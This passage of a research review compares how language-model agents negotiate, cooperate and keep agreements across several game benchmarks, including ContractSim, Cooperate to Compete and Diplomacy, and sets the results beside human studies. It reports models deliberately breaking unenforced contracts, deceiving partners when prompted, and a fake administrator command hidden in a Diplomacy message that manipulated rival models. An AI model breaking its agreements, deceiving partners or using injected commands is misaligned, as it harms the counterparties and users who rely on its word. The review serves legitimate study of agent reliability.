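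The task in *CoopEval* is also simpler. A contract attaches payments to the players' actions, and once it is in force each player makes a single choice. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that contracts do well because they make the changed incentives explicit. A Prog-Points contract does that too, but the players must then ask for chips, agree on trades and follow a route before anyone is paid. In a stag hunt, one of the simplest games in *CoopEval*, both players do best by cooperating as long as each expects the other to. Yet contracts were the only mechanism that didn't solve this game for two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen-30B. Tewolde warns that the results apply to particular implementations, and that a different way of proposing and choosing contracts could change the ranking.

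More capable models would probably make fewer outright mistakes. In Liang and Xu's price negotiations, the least capable models accepted contracts that lost money for one side 19.2% of the time, the middle group 0.6%, and the most capable never. A P-Red played by one of the most capable models would probably stop signing one-for-one contracts that leave it with 70 points or less. It is harder to predict whether it would find the profitable route instead, because the buyers and sellers in those negotiations haggled over quantity and price and had no board to plan across.

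Newer models still divide the gains unevenly. With contracts in *CoopEval*, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.06 with reasoning on and 1.14 with it off, both more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.83 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 (with a margin of error of 0.29). Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" to partners that occasionally defected.

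## Do language models keep agreements that nothing enforces?

In CT-Bench, software carries out contracts by transferring the chips or points, so they don't test whether a model would keep an agreement voluntarily. Players can break Pay-for-Partner promises, and on average they broke about a third of those that came due, though all six models tested date from 2025.

ContractSim, the set of tests behind *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, gives better evidence on newer models (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol). It is a game about a supplier and a customer, with no board, chips or routes, but as in Pay-for-Partner, one side has to deliver before the other has finished paying.

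### Negotiating and performing a contract

In the main version of the game, a customer wants pizza, pasta and soup from a caterer over 11 weeks. The customer pays in the six odd-numbered weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients and delivers in the five even-numbered weeks. The customer's score is what remains of a $200 budget plus the value it places on the dishes it receives. The caterer's score is its profit.

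In the negotiation stage, the customer and the caterer have up to 50 rounds to agree on a contract in ordinary language. The contract must state the price of each dish, the quantities for each delivery and the amount of each payment. If they fail to agree, the customer scores 200 and the caterer makes no profit.

In the performance stage, each side decides each week what it will actually pay or deliver. The players can't talk, renegotiate or claim a refund, and no third party enforces the contract. The last event is a payment in week 11, when the customer already has all its food.

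The researchers created six environments that differed in uncertainty, dish values and the caterer's starting cash. Every pairing of the three models negotiated three times in each environment, and 159 of the 162 negotiations ended in agreement. The researchers calculated that 84.9% of the contracts would benefit both sides if both kept them. In the other 15.1%, at least one model had agreed to something worse than no deal.

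Uncertainty caused most of the problems. In the hardest environment, ingredient prices change at random, and the caterer receives between half and all of what it pays for. The ingredients for a pizza cost about $6 on average, or about $8 after allowing for missing deliveries, and the customer values the pizza at only $12. Contracts in this environment benefited both sides on average for only 3 of the 9 pairings, compared with all 9 in the four easier environments. Good deals were possible, since simple programmed negotiators that gradually lowered their demands found some.

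### Programmed partners as a yardstick

When two models play each other and a deal collapses, it can be hard to tell which of them caused it. The researchers therefore tested performance by pairing each model with software that follows a fixed policy:

- The complier keeps the contract whatever its partner does, and earns as much as it can within the terms.
- The conditional complier keeps the contract until its partner breaks it, then stops paying or delivering for good.
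- The exploiter pays or delivers nothing from the start.

If a model breaks a contract that a conditional complier has kept, the complier's behaviour can't excuse the breach. The software can also take the model's role, which shows what an honest player could have earned from the same contract. Even the software broke 2.8% of contracts as a caterer because it sometimes ran short of ingredients, so a few breaches are unavoidable.

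For the stage of ContractSim that tests whether models keep contracts, the researchers generated 180 contracts and gave each one to a fresh copy of the model, with a prompt stating that it had negotiated the deal. This separates keeping a contract from negotiating a good one, but it also means that ContractSim never tests whether a model keeps a promise it made itself.

### How often the models broke contracts

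The table shows what happened when the partner was a conditional complier. A breach counts here only if the model broke the contract before its partner did. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the reasoning behind each breach and judged whether the breach was deliberate.

| Role | Player | Games with a breach | Breaches judged deliberate | Average score ($) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Customer | Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 90% | 347 |
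| Customer | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 96% | 356 |
| Customer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 95% | 366 |
| Customer | Conditional complier | 0% | – | 344 |
| Caterer | Claude Opus 5 | 42% | 89% | 54 |
| Caterer | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16% | 28% | 41 |
| Caterer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 29% | 50% | 55 |
| Caterer | Conditional complier | 3% | – | 49 |

The rates range from 16% to 90%, and no model was the most reliable in both roles. Claude Opus 5 broke the fewest contracts as a customer and the most as a caterer.

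As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke nearly every contract, usually by making the first five payments and withholding the sixth after the last delivery. It therefore kept the contract on 83% of its turns, so counting turns makes it look much more reliable than counting games does.

GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly more money by breaking contracts. As a customer, it scored $22 more than the conditional complier, an honest software player, did in the same role. Removing the gains from its breaches lowers its average from $366 to $336, less than the conditional complier earned.

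The threat of retaliation made little difference. The models broke contracts at similar rates when their partner was the unconditional complier, which never retaliates. With that partner, GPT-5.6 Sol broke 87% of contracts as a customer. However, the models weren't told what policy their partner followed, and retaliation can't deter a customer that waits until the final payment to break the contract.

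All three models protected themselves fairly well against the exploiter. As customers, they stopped paying in at least 89% of the games in which the caterer had cheated first. As a caterer, Claude Opus 5 reacted more slowly and lost an average of $20 on ingredients for a customer that never paid, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing.

### Were the contracts too hard to keep?

A caterer can break a contract by accident if a tomato delivery falls short. The researchers checked for this by varying the chance that a careful caterer could fulfil the contract, from about 55% to 95%. The models' breach rate did not fall as the contracts became easier to fulfil. It also stayed high when the contracts allowed for a shortfall, for example by letting the caterer replace one pizza with two portions of pasta.

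Difficulty explains almost none of the breaches by customers, who only have to hand over an agreed sum. Claude Opus 5.5 attributed none of these breaches to poor planning.

Whether caterers keep their agreements depends on the model. About two thirds of Gemini 3.6 Flash's breaches as a caterer were planning failures, in which it meant to deliver but lacked the ingredients or cash. If the judgements are right, it deliberately broke only about 4% of its catering contracts, compared with about 37% for Claude Opus 5. In one game, Claude Opus 5 delivered everything on time until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients. It then worked out that giving up the payments was cheaper than finishing the job, and stopped delivering.

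One model made these judgements in a single pass, leaving out 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 162 customer breaches because those had no usable reasoning. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the customer results don't depend on them, since paying a bill is easy.

### What different instructions changed

The standard prompt asked the models to maximise their utility or profit. The researchers tested added instructions one at a time, and two greatly reduced breaches. One told the model to avoid being the first to violate the contract and to plan ahead so that it would not be forced to. The other told it that this was a repeated game and that it might lose future contracts with the same partner if it violated one. With instructions like these, breach rates fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%.

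Advice to plan ahead and consider several possible outcomes had no significant effect on its own, which is further evidence that most breaches were choices rather than mistakes.

The models earned less when they kept their contracts. When given both instructions, their scores as customers fell towards the conditional complier's, so most of their earlier advantage had come from cheating. Their scores as caterers fell well below the conditional complier's. Honest caterers have to buy enough ingredients to survive bad luck, and the software was better at this than the models.

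The instruction about future contracts works because it changes what a selfish agent should do. Suppose a player earns *R* from a contract that both sides keep, *T* from cheating a partner who keeps it, and *P* when the two don't trade. After each contract, there is a probability *δ* that they will have the chance to make another, but one breach ends their trade for good. Keeping every contract is worth *R*/(1 − *δ*) in total, and cheating now is worth *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Keeping them is at least as good if:

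*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

The researchers prove this condition but don't put numbers into it. ContractSim's averages give a rough estimate for customers, with *R* = 344 for the honest software, *T* = 366 for GPT-5.6 Sol and *P* = 200 for no trade. The result is 22/166, so about a 13% chance of another equally good contract would be enough to make a selfish customer pay its last bill.

### Repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts

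In ContractSim, future dealings existed only as a sentence in the prompt. Tewolde and colleagues tested the real thing in *CoopEval*, along with three other ways to make cooperation pay. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, they used three games in which selfish players do badly together:

- In the public goods game, three players decide whether to contribute to a pot that grows and is then shared equally.
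- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers gain by slightly undercutting each other's price.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who can share the returns or keep them.

The six models played in every possible combination and made more than 50,000 decisions in total. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. They gave the actions neutral labels so that models would be less likely to recognise a textbook game. Scores again run from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates).

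| Mechanism | How it works | Average score |
|---|---|---:|
| None | Players meet once | 0.072 |
| Reputation, with longer history | Partners change, and players see the records of a partner and of that partner's earlier partners | 0.227 |
| Reputation, with shorter history | Partners change, and players see only a partner's own record | 0.321 |
| Repetition | The same players meet again and remember recent rounds | 0.587 |
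| Mediation | Players can let a mediator with a published plan choose their action | 0.695 |
| Contracts | Players agree on payments that depend on their actions | 0.801 |

The models chose both mediators and contracts by proposing versions and voting on them. The two mechanisms with the highest scores are also the only two that software carries out. Payments happen automatically once players accept a contract, so the score of 0.801 shows that models can write and accept useful contracts, as in CT-Bench, but not that they would pay voluntarily.

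Repetition and reputation are closer to unenforced agreements, because only other players' reactions discourage cheating. Tewolde and colleagues proved that reputation, like repetition and contracts, can support full cooperation among rational players, although the version of reputation with a shorter history does so only under a weaker definition of equilibrium. But always defecting is still an equilibrium, so the proof doesn't establish which outcome players will reach.

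The models used reputation badly. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record, which gives agents no reason to build a good reputation. Tewolde suggests that long histories are hard to interpret. A reputation system with an agreed rule for judging past behaviour might work better.

How well cooperation works without enforcement also depends heavily on which models are playing. In the simulated evolution mentioned earlier, the score under repetition rose from 0.587 to 0.992 as the more successful models spread, so such cooperation can work very well once the models that handle it poorly have mostly disappeared.

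### Did the models fail to cooperate, or did they obey?

ContractSim's customers broke their contracts after the researchers told them to prioritise maximising their private utility. Whether this counts against the models depends on what that instruction means.

One reading is that the models that withheld payment were following their instructions. After the last delivery, the customer gains nothing by making the final payment, and the prompt mentions no penalty, future business or duty to pay. Withholding the money is the best move for a player with that goal, just as refusing to help for free is the best move for CT-Bench's P-Red. The models also broke far fewer contracts when told not to, so they were evidently able to keep them. On this reading, Claude Opus 5 followed its instructions less closely than GPT-5.6 Sol did, because it usually paid.

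The other reading is based on the rest of the prompt, which says "Aim to perform the contract in a way that maximizes your private utility". To perform a contract normally means to carry it out, so the model could have taken this as a request to do as well as possible within the terms. People who ask an assistant to get them the cheapest catering do not usually want it to accept the food and leave the last bill unpaid, and they might be liable for the debt.

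*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* argues that keeping a contract can be rational even if the two sides will never meet again. A caterer that can foresee that a customer plans to cheat will refuse to sign if being cheated is worse than having no deal. A customer that can bind itself to a plan therefore does better by planning to pay, because otherwise it gets no contract. Philosophers call this resolute choice, which means that an agent picks the best overall plan and sticks to it even when it could gain by abandoning the plan later.

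The argument is sound for serious cheating by agents whose plans others can predict, but much weaker for the most common breach in the experiment. As a customer of the unconditional complier, GPT-5.6 Sol gained about $30 more per contract than it would have by playing honestly, while an honest caterer's average profit was about $50. If that gain came mostly at the caterer's expense, the caterer would still have made about $20 and would have had reason to sign even if it had known about the breach in advance. The researchers acknowledge that small breaches near the end can escape both a refusal to sign and later retaliation, and that outside incentives may be needed to prevent them.

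Obedience can't be the whole explanation either, because the wording of the game affected how often models cheated. The researchers retold the hardest environment as stories about hotel cleaning and AI hosting. They changed the names and multiplied all the sums of money by 100 or 1,000. This leaves the best strategy the same, so an agent that simply calculated the most profitable move would behave the same way in all three versions. But across both roles and all the programmed partners, Claude Opus 5 broke the contract first in 32% of the original catering games, 44% of hotel games and 57% of hosting games.

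Studies of simpler promises also find that behaviour depends heavily on the model and the game. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three models write a private plan, announce an action publicly and then act, over ten rounds of six different games. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another. In the games with the most deception, the models had privately planned more than 90% of these breaches before making the announcement. Some models treated announcements as binding and others did not, and the resulting gap in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

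Some promise-breaking looks less calculated. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a public promise and then let them choose an action privately in a one-off game. The models broke the promise in 56.6% of cases, and most models usually did so without mentioning the breach in their reasoning. The researchers had assigned the promises, and some of the breaches harmed nobody, which weakens the result as evidence of dishonesty.

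These results suggest that current models do not reliably treat an agreement as a limit on how they pursue their assigned goal. That matters to the unpaid caterer whichever reading is right. Telling a model to keep its word helps a great deal, but the person using it may profit from a broken agreement and so may choose not to. This is why Tewolde prefers to change the rules of the interaction rather than the agents' instructions. A platform where agents from many companies trade can't assume that every agent has been told to be honest.

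ContractSim could better separate the two readings by asking the model to represent a customer without telling it to maximise anything. If breaches became rare, the profit instruction would be their main cause, but if they remained common, obedience to that instruction would not explain them well. Giving models contracts they had negotiated themselves would also show whether they keep their own promises more often than ones researchers wrote for them.

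## What changes when several players compete for one win?

In CT-Bench, both players can finish with 70 points, and neither loses anything when the other does well. When only one player can win, helping a partner may make you lose the game, even if the partner helps you in return.

Cooperation can still make sense if there are more than two players. Suppose four players each have a 25% chance of winning. Two of them agree to attack only the others, which raises their own chances to 35% each and lowers the others' to 15%. The four chances still add up to 100%, so the allies' gain comes entirely from the other two players. The alliance is unlikely to last, because each ally is now the other's strongest rival.

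Players who face several opponents can choose their partners. A CT-Bench player who is short of a chip can get it from only one other player. With three opponents, a player who dislikes an offer can seek a better one from someone else, and a player who has been cheated can join the others against the cheat.

### A conquest game with private deals

Cooperate to Compete, the conquest game mentioned earlier, tests this kind of short-lived cooperation. O'Neill and colleagues based it on Risk, a board game in which players fight for territory with troops and dice, but made the map much smaller so that success would depend less on planning and more on dealing with other players.

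Four players share a map of 12 territories. Ten of the territories form four regions, and the other two are chokepoints that control movement across the middle. Each player's secret objective is to control two diagonally opposite regions, and the first to do so wins. There are only two such pairs, so at least two players always want the same land. Players with different objectives have reason to cooperate until one of them is about to win.

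Players see only the territories they hold or border, so information is worth trading. On each turn, a player places new troops and can then attack, move troops, open one private conversation of up to eight messages, and give up to two troops to opponents. These two troops come from a separate allowance that players can't use for themselves or save for later. The only downside of giving them away is that a rival gets stronger, whereas a CT-Bench player who gives away a chip loses 5 points.

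Players can break their deals because nothing enforces them. In one game between agents, Yellow hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted, allied with both Blue and Green, and then persuaded Blue to attack Green. Blue later betrayed Yellow. Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, renewed the alliance, used Blue's troops, and won by turning on Blue.

### How people bargained with the agents

O'Neill and colleagues recruited 40 students and faculty members at the University of California, Berkeley. They played 82 games, each with one person against three agents. Each agent ran on one of six models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 Mini, and Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning. The researchers then replayed the same 82 starting positions with only agents. In one set of replays, a model chosen at random from the six took the human's seat in each game. In another, Gemini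 3.1 Pro always took it.

| | Humans | Mixed agents | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 73.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises to give troops, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Promises of troops received, per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Separate agreements per deal | 1.52 | 2.25 | 1.97 |
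| Promises kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Opponents approached per game | 1.94 | 1.60 | 1.88 |

The published paper gives two figures for how often humans closed a deal. The rate is 73.5% in the introduction and the detailed results, where it has a margin of error, but 83.5% in one passage of the main text. The lower figure is better supported, but humans closed fewer deals than the agents by either figure.

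People were also harder to bargain with. They made more counteroffers than the agents, although the difference from the mixed agents fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). The gap in promises of troops was much larger. People received more than five for every one they made, while the agents made more than they received.

The data only partly support the claim in the paper's summary that humans are "significantly less reliable partners" than the agents. Humans kept fewer promises than Gemini 3.1 Pro, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between humans and the mixed agents could easily be chance (p = 0.43). All the human players came from one university and faced only AI opponents, so the games don't show how reliable they would be with one another.

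Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as the humans but played very differently. It accepted most offers unchanged, gave away troops freely and kept more of its promises. Tough bargaining is therefore not the only way to win this game. Gemini resembled the humans mainly in how it managed relationships. It approached about as many opponents as they did and, like them, was more willing than the mixed agents to attack players it also negotiated with.

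O'Neill and colleagues also converted the results into ratings. Their method, a version of the Plackett–Luce model, gives each type of player a strength and assumes that:

chance of winning = player's strength / sum of all four players' strengths

A player twice as strong as each of three equal opponents would win 40% of games, which is close to the humans' actual win rate. The humans' rating was level with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning, and above the three weaker models' ratings. The ratings depend only on who won each game, so an agent that keeps every deal gets the same rating as one that breaks every deal and wins as often.

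### Prompts that changed the win rate

The next experiment tested whether agents would win more if they negotiated differently. In games from 162 starting positions, the researchers changed one agent and left its three opponents unchanged. One version of the agent couldn't negotiate. Each of the others had an extra instruction to keep to a single alliance partner, propose deals that favoured itself, ask opponents for troops, or use deception "when necessary".

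| Change to one agent | Games won | Negotiations with deception | Promises kept | Troop promises made, per deal | Troop promises received, per deal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No negotiation | 12.3% | – | – | – | – |
| Single partner | 16.7% | 7.4% | 77.0% | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| No change | 22.2% | 21.1% | 70.6% | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Bargain harder | 30.9% | 30.3% | 63.9% | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Seek troops | 30.9% | 22.9% | 69.6% | 0.53 | 0.56 |
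| Deceive | 32.7% | 83.0% | 62.2% | 0.40 | 0.31 |

Losing the ability to negotiate cut an agent's win rate by almost half (p = 0.013). This is good evidence that deals matter in the game, but the other three players could still negotiate, so the result measures the disadvantage of being the only one who can't. If nobody could negotiate, the four players' win rates would still average 25%.

The agent with a single partner was the most honest of those that could negotiate, and it won the least. Its win rate was not significantly below the baseline (p = 0.10), so this is only weak evidence that loyalty reduces an agent's chance of winning. It also had an unusually rigid instruction to return to the same partner every turn "regardless of circumstances".

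The other three instructions all raised the win rate. They are too close to rank, since 30.9% is 50 wins out of 162 and 32.7% is 53. Their p-values range from 0.017 to 0.041, and none of the five results would remain significant under the strictest common correction for five comparisons. The general finding that these agents gain by asking for more is more believable than any single result, because two different instructions support it.

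Deception wasn't necessary to win. The agent that sought troops won as often as the one that bargained harder, and its honesty hardly changed from the baseline. It promised more troops than before, but the number other players promised it nearly doubled.

The deception prompt quadrupled the share of negotiations with deception but lowered the share of promises kept by only eight percentage points. Software checked promises against later moves. To measure deception, GPT-5.2 read the agent's private reasoning and judged whether it had lied, misled its partner or hidden something important in bad faith. An agent can hide its objective and still do everything it promised. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, deceived more often than the mixed agents (31.2% against 20.2% of negotiations) but also kept more promises.

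It is also unclear how much of the extra success came from lying. The prompt included an instruction to convince opponents that actions helping the agent were also in their own interests, which calls for persuasion as well as deception. The agent also approached more opponents and made more counteroffers than before. Testing a prompt that kept the instruction to persuade but prohibited lying would show what deception adds.

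### Bargaining without conversation

Some games with one winner involve plenty of bargaining but almost no cooperation. *Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) adapts the German card game *Kuhhandel*, in which four players collect sets of four animal cards. A player's score is the total value of their completed sets multiplied by the number of sets. A set of horses alone scores 1,000 points, but adding a set of donkeys, worth 500, raises the score to (1,000 + 500) × 2 = 3,000.

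One of the two ways players get cards is by auction. The player whose turn it is draws a card, and the others bid for it. That player, the auctioneer, can then sell the card to the highest bidder or keep it by paying that bidder the amount of the bid. The auctioneer can therefore benefit from a high bid by selling the card or from a low bid by keeping it.

A player can instead challenge an opponent who owns the same kind of animal. The challenger offers money cards face down, so the opponent sees how many there are but not their value. The opponent can accept the money unseen and hand over the animal, or make a hidden counteroffer. If the opponent makes a counteroffer, the players exchange their offers, and whoever offered more gets the animal. Some money cards are worth zero, so a challenger can bluff with a pile of them, but any counteroffer above zero beats that bluff.

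An accepted offer can benefit the two players involved at the expense of the other two. However, players can't send messages or make promises, so they can't build alliances or break agreements.

Müller and Müller tested seven inexpensive models and three simple programs over 242 games. The best program, TrackerAgent, records the cards that players have revealed, estimates how much money each opponent has, and bids just above what they can afford. SetRaceAgent concentrates on sets that are nearly complete. EconomyAgent limits its spending and tries not to enrich opponents who are already rich.

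The program TrackerAgent was rated above six of the seven models, and SetRaceAgent above five. Only Gemini 3 Flash was rated above both, and it won 72.9% of its games. TrackerAgent's lead over Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was well within the margin of error, but the gap between the programs and the weakest models was large. When one model faced three programs, Gemini 3 Flash won 67.9% of games and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite won 50%. DeepSeek v3.2, GPT-5.4 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite each won between 0% and 14.3%, less than the 25% that would be an equal share among four players.

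The weaker models mostly lost because they spent their money badly. Gemini 3 Flash scored 1.77 points for each coin it spent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.23. In one game, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite challenged an opponent for a goose with no money and lost to a counteroffer of 10 coins. DeepSeek v3.2 once raised its own bid from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds while nobody else was bidding.

That last mistake, raising one's own bid, is a poor general measure of bad play. The successful TrackerAgent did it in 59% of its bids and SetRaceAgent in 67%, while Claude Haiku 4.5, which finished near the bottom, did it in only 9%. Müller and Müller point out that a player may do this deliberately if it expects a rival to return to the auction.

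The results are an easy standard for the programs to beat, because the models ran at low reasoning effort and had to read the game state as text, while the programs received exact data. Stronger models might well avoid these errors. There were no human players for comparison.

Success in this kind of game may have little to do with cooperation. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, cooperated well with a copy of itself in CT-Bench's Pay-for-Partner mode but won only 7.1% of games against the three programs in *Cattle Trade*.

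Win rate and score can rank players differently. TrackerAgent won more often than Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (53.6% against 44.9%) but had a lower median score (3,550 against 3,930). The rating system, TrueSkill, places TrackerAgent higher because it uses finishing order and ignores the margin. The models' prompt included both winning and maximising expected score as goals, without ranking them.

### Diplomacy, with and without a winner

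Diplomacy is the best-known game of temporary alliances. Seven players represent European powers before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres, which support armies and fleets. The first player to hold 18 of them wins. Players negotiate in private and then reveal their orders at the same time. Every unit is equally strong, so a player often needs a neighbour's support to win a battle.

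In *Welfare Diplomacy*, Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) argued that standard Diplomacy is a poor test of cooperation because the players as a group can never do better or worse. They changed the rules so that nobody wins and the game ends after a set number of years. Each year, players earn points equal to their supply centres minus their military units. A country with five centres and five armies earns nothing. If it disbands the armies, it earns five points a year but has no units to stop its neighbours from taking its centres.

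All seven countries can now prosper if they disarm, and the researchers proved that a simplified version of the game has stable agreements to disarm. They measured a group's success by multiplying its players' points, so the group scores zero if any player has none. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the same product when each player would get zero points without a deal.

The best models of the time, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, did better on this measure than random players, but they were easy to exploit. The researchers built an agent that played peacefully until the others had largely disarmed, switched to a program trained for conquest, and then disarmed to collect its points. A single such agent gained by breaking the peace. The models often failed to defend themselves and kept attributing peaceful motives to the attacker long after the attacks began. These results come from very few games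 and from models more than three years old, but the test reveals a weakness that would not show up in games between identical peaceful agents.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) returned to the standard rules and let any language model play with full negotiation and without special training, mainly by improving the text description of the board. Each tested model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. The tested model's score combined how long it survived, how many supply centres it held and, if it won, how early.

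OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2 points, followed by Kimi-K2 with 40.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 39.5. The margins of error are around 3 points, so the three are effectively tied. They differed widely in how often they kept their promises. In a smaller sample of eight games per model, Kimi-K2 broke 51.2% of its promises and Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2%. A language model judged whether each promise had been kept, and its judgements agreed only moderately across repeat runs. Some broken promises may have been mistakes, since the game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid.

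The four models in this analysis broke about 60% to 78% of their promises to join an attack or support another player's units, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. A model that mostly promises to stay neutral will therefore look more reliable than one that offers help. The share of promises kept in Cooperate to Compete has the same problem, because agreements there range from not attacking a player to giving them troops.

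Every's *AI Diplomacy*, an account of the project by its organiser, reported that the most successful models "learned to lie, deceive, and betray". The later figures don't show such a simple pattern. Mistral-Small, for example, broke more than three quarters of its promises of support but scored only 31.1.

Good relations may hold a strong player back. o3 led Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without negotiation (p = 0.021) but by only 0.65 with it, a lead that could easily be chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3, which other players regarded more warmly, became reluctant to take territory from its allies. Kimi-K2 may equally have gained more from talking than o3 did, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

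In a separate experiment, a model playing Turkey had to win over six hostile countries, all played by Mistral-Small. Appeals to reason, fairness and empathy achieved little. Lies worked in about 11% of attempts, and a fake administrator command hidden in a message worked in 31%. The fake command exploits a weakness in how a language model handles instructions, so winning with it would show no skill at bargaining or cooperation.

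### What a win rate can say about cooperation

Win rates are most clearly useful for showing whether making deals helps the player who makes them. To test this, researchers have to change one player's ability to negotiate and keep everything else the same, as O'Neill and colleagues did. A high win rate alone is not enough, because a player may win through tactics rather than negotiation.

The best-documented case is Cicero, a Meta program that combined a language model with a separate system for planning moves. It attracted wide attention in 2022 for playing Diplomacy at a human level while negotiating in English. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games between people and copies of Cicero, and Cicero won 20. But copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good.

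Cicero was still the better player, but its messages apparently weren't the reason. In 180 games between copies of the program, the most useful kind of message added about 0.2 supply centres to a player's result, too little to distinguish from no effect. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. In the games with people, Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded each player's planned moves before the talks and compared them with the final orders. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to change another person's plans, while Cicero succeeded in 10.9%.

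Communication may matter more among skilled human players. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) found that winners of human games used more negotiation tactics than losers, even when both held the same number of supply centres. This correlation doesn't prove that the tactics won the games.

When several players compete for one win, a player's win rate is a much weaker measure of whether it is good for its partners. O'Neill and colleagues' deceptive agent won about 10 percentage points more often, and because each game has only one winner, its opponents' combined win rate must have fallen by the same amount. A company that wants an agent to beat its competitors might see this as an improvement, but anyone deciding whether to make a deal with that agent should treat it as a warning.

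The win rate also can't show what would happen if everyone used the same strategy. If all four agents in Cooperate to Compete received the deception prompt, each would win 25% of games on average, the same as if all four were honest. The difference can show up in Welfare Diplomacy because the players' combined score isn't fixed. One exploiter among peaceful GPT-4 agents came out ahead, but seven exploiters did worse as a group than seven peaceful GPT-4 agents.

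To measure cooperation in a game with one winner, researchers need to look at how an agent's partners do. They could compare how often its allies win with how often players in similar positions win without that alliance. An agent whose allies regularly do better than they would have alone is a good partner, at least for a while, even if it also wins often. If its allies regularly do worse, its success depends on finding new players who don't yet know its record. Such players are easy to find in these tests because the agents start every game with no memory of the last one.

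## How do people play these games?

The six models in CT-Bench averaged a normalised joint reward of 0.77 when they had to rely on promises instead of contracts. That is above the no-trade score of 0.5, but it doesn't show whether the models played well. A score of 0.95 from pairs of people on the same boards would point to a weakness in the models, while a score of 0.65 would mean that the game is hard.

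CT-Bench included no human players, so the best evidence of how people play comes from older versions of Colored Trails and a related chip-trading game. The rules of these games differ too much from CT-Bench's to compare scores directly, but the results show how often people trade, whom they help and how well they keep promises.

### Students and the programs they wrote

For the 2004 experiments, Grosz and colleagues recruited 208 computer science students at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, who played 143 games in groups of four. The players negotiated through a restricted set of messages, sent each other chips, and then moved. Nothing enforced their agreements, and all chips arrived at once, so nobody could see what a partner had sent before sending their own. The researchers told players to maximise their own scores, not to beat the others.

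When players could not see one another's chips and each player's score depended only on their own result, an average of 2.53 players reached the goal on the board where all four needed help, although theory predicted no trade. On the board with one self-sufficient player, the average was 2.41. If that player always finished, about 47% of the other three got the help they needed, compared with 63% of players on the first board.

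A small stake in the others' scores seems to have helped more players finish. When each player also received 10% of the others' average score, the average number who finished on the first board rose from 2.53 to 2.83 with chips hidden, and from 2.44 to 3.30 with chips visible. On the board with a self-sufficient player, the stake was 90%, but the number rose only from 2.41 to 2.73 with chips hidden and hardly changed with chips visible. Grosz and colleagues attribute the weak scores in that last group to small numbers and players' errors. Across all the games, the increase was statistically significant (p = 0.01).

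The self-sufficient player is the closest human counterpart to CT-Bench's P-Red. In this role, 81% of people both sent and received chips, and only 11% stayed out of trading altogether. They traded less often than players who needed help, as the researchers had expected, but they were more likely to give chips away for nothing. The 81% figure shows that people with nothing to gain on the board itself usually traded with those who were stuck, which GPT-4.1 hardly ever did in CT-Bench without a contract. It doesn't measure generosity, because it would also include a player who demanded five chips for one.

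Grosz and colleagues also asked 23 teams of students from the same courses to write programs that would play the game, and 11 of them produced one that worked. For comparison, the researchers wrote three programs. The least cooperative never gave a chip away. The most cooperative almost always answered requests, and offered two chips for one when it needed help. The table shows games among four people or four copies of one program, with chips hidden and no reward for the others' scores.

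| Players | Finished, all need help | Average score | Finished, one self-sufficient | Average score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low-cooperation program | 0 | 36 | 1 | 72 |
| Students' programs | 1.2 | 95 | 1.1 | 70 |
| Medium-cooperation program | 2 | 137 | 1 | 73 |
| People | 2.53 | 161 | 2.41 | 142 |
| High-cooperation program | 4 | 237 | 4 | 223 |

The programs did much worse than people, though the researchers had expected them to do slightly better because software can compare more routes and send more messages. Route finding can't explain the gap, because people and programs had the same route finder. The programs also sent more messages than people and about as many chips. But in the self-sufficient role, 81% of the programs took no part in any exchange, and none gave a chip without getting one back.

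So the students, or people very like them, wrote programs more selfish than themselves. Most of the design documents gave the aim as reaching the goal with as many chips as possible, and hardly any used the scoring rule to reason about exchanges. The researchers say that eleven programs are too few to show that this happens generally. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an agent with instructions written in advance will bargain as its owner would.

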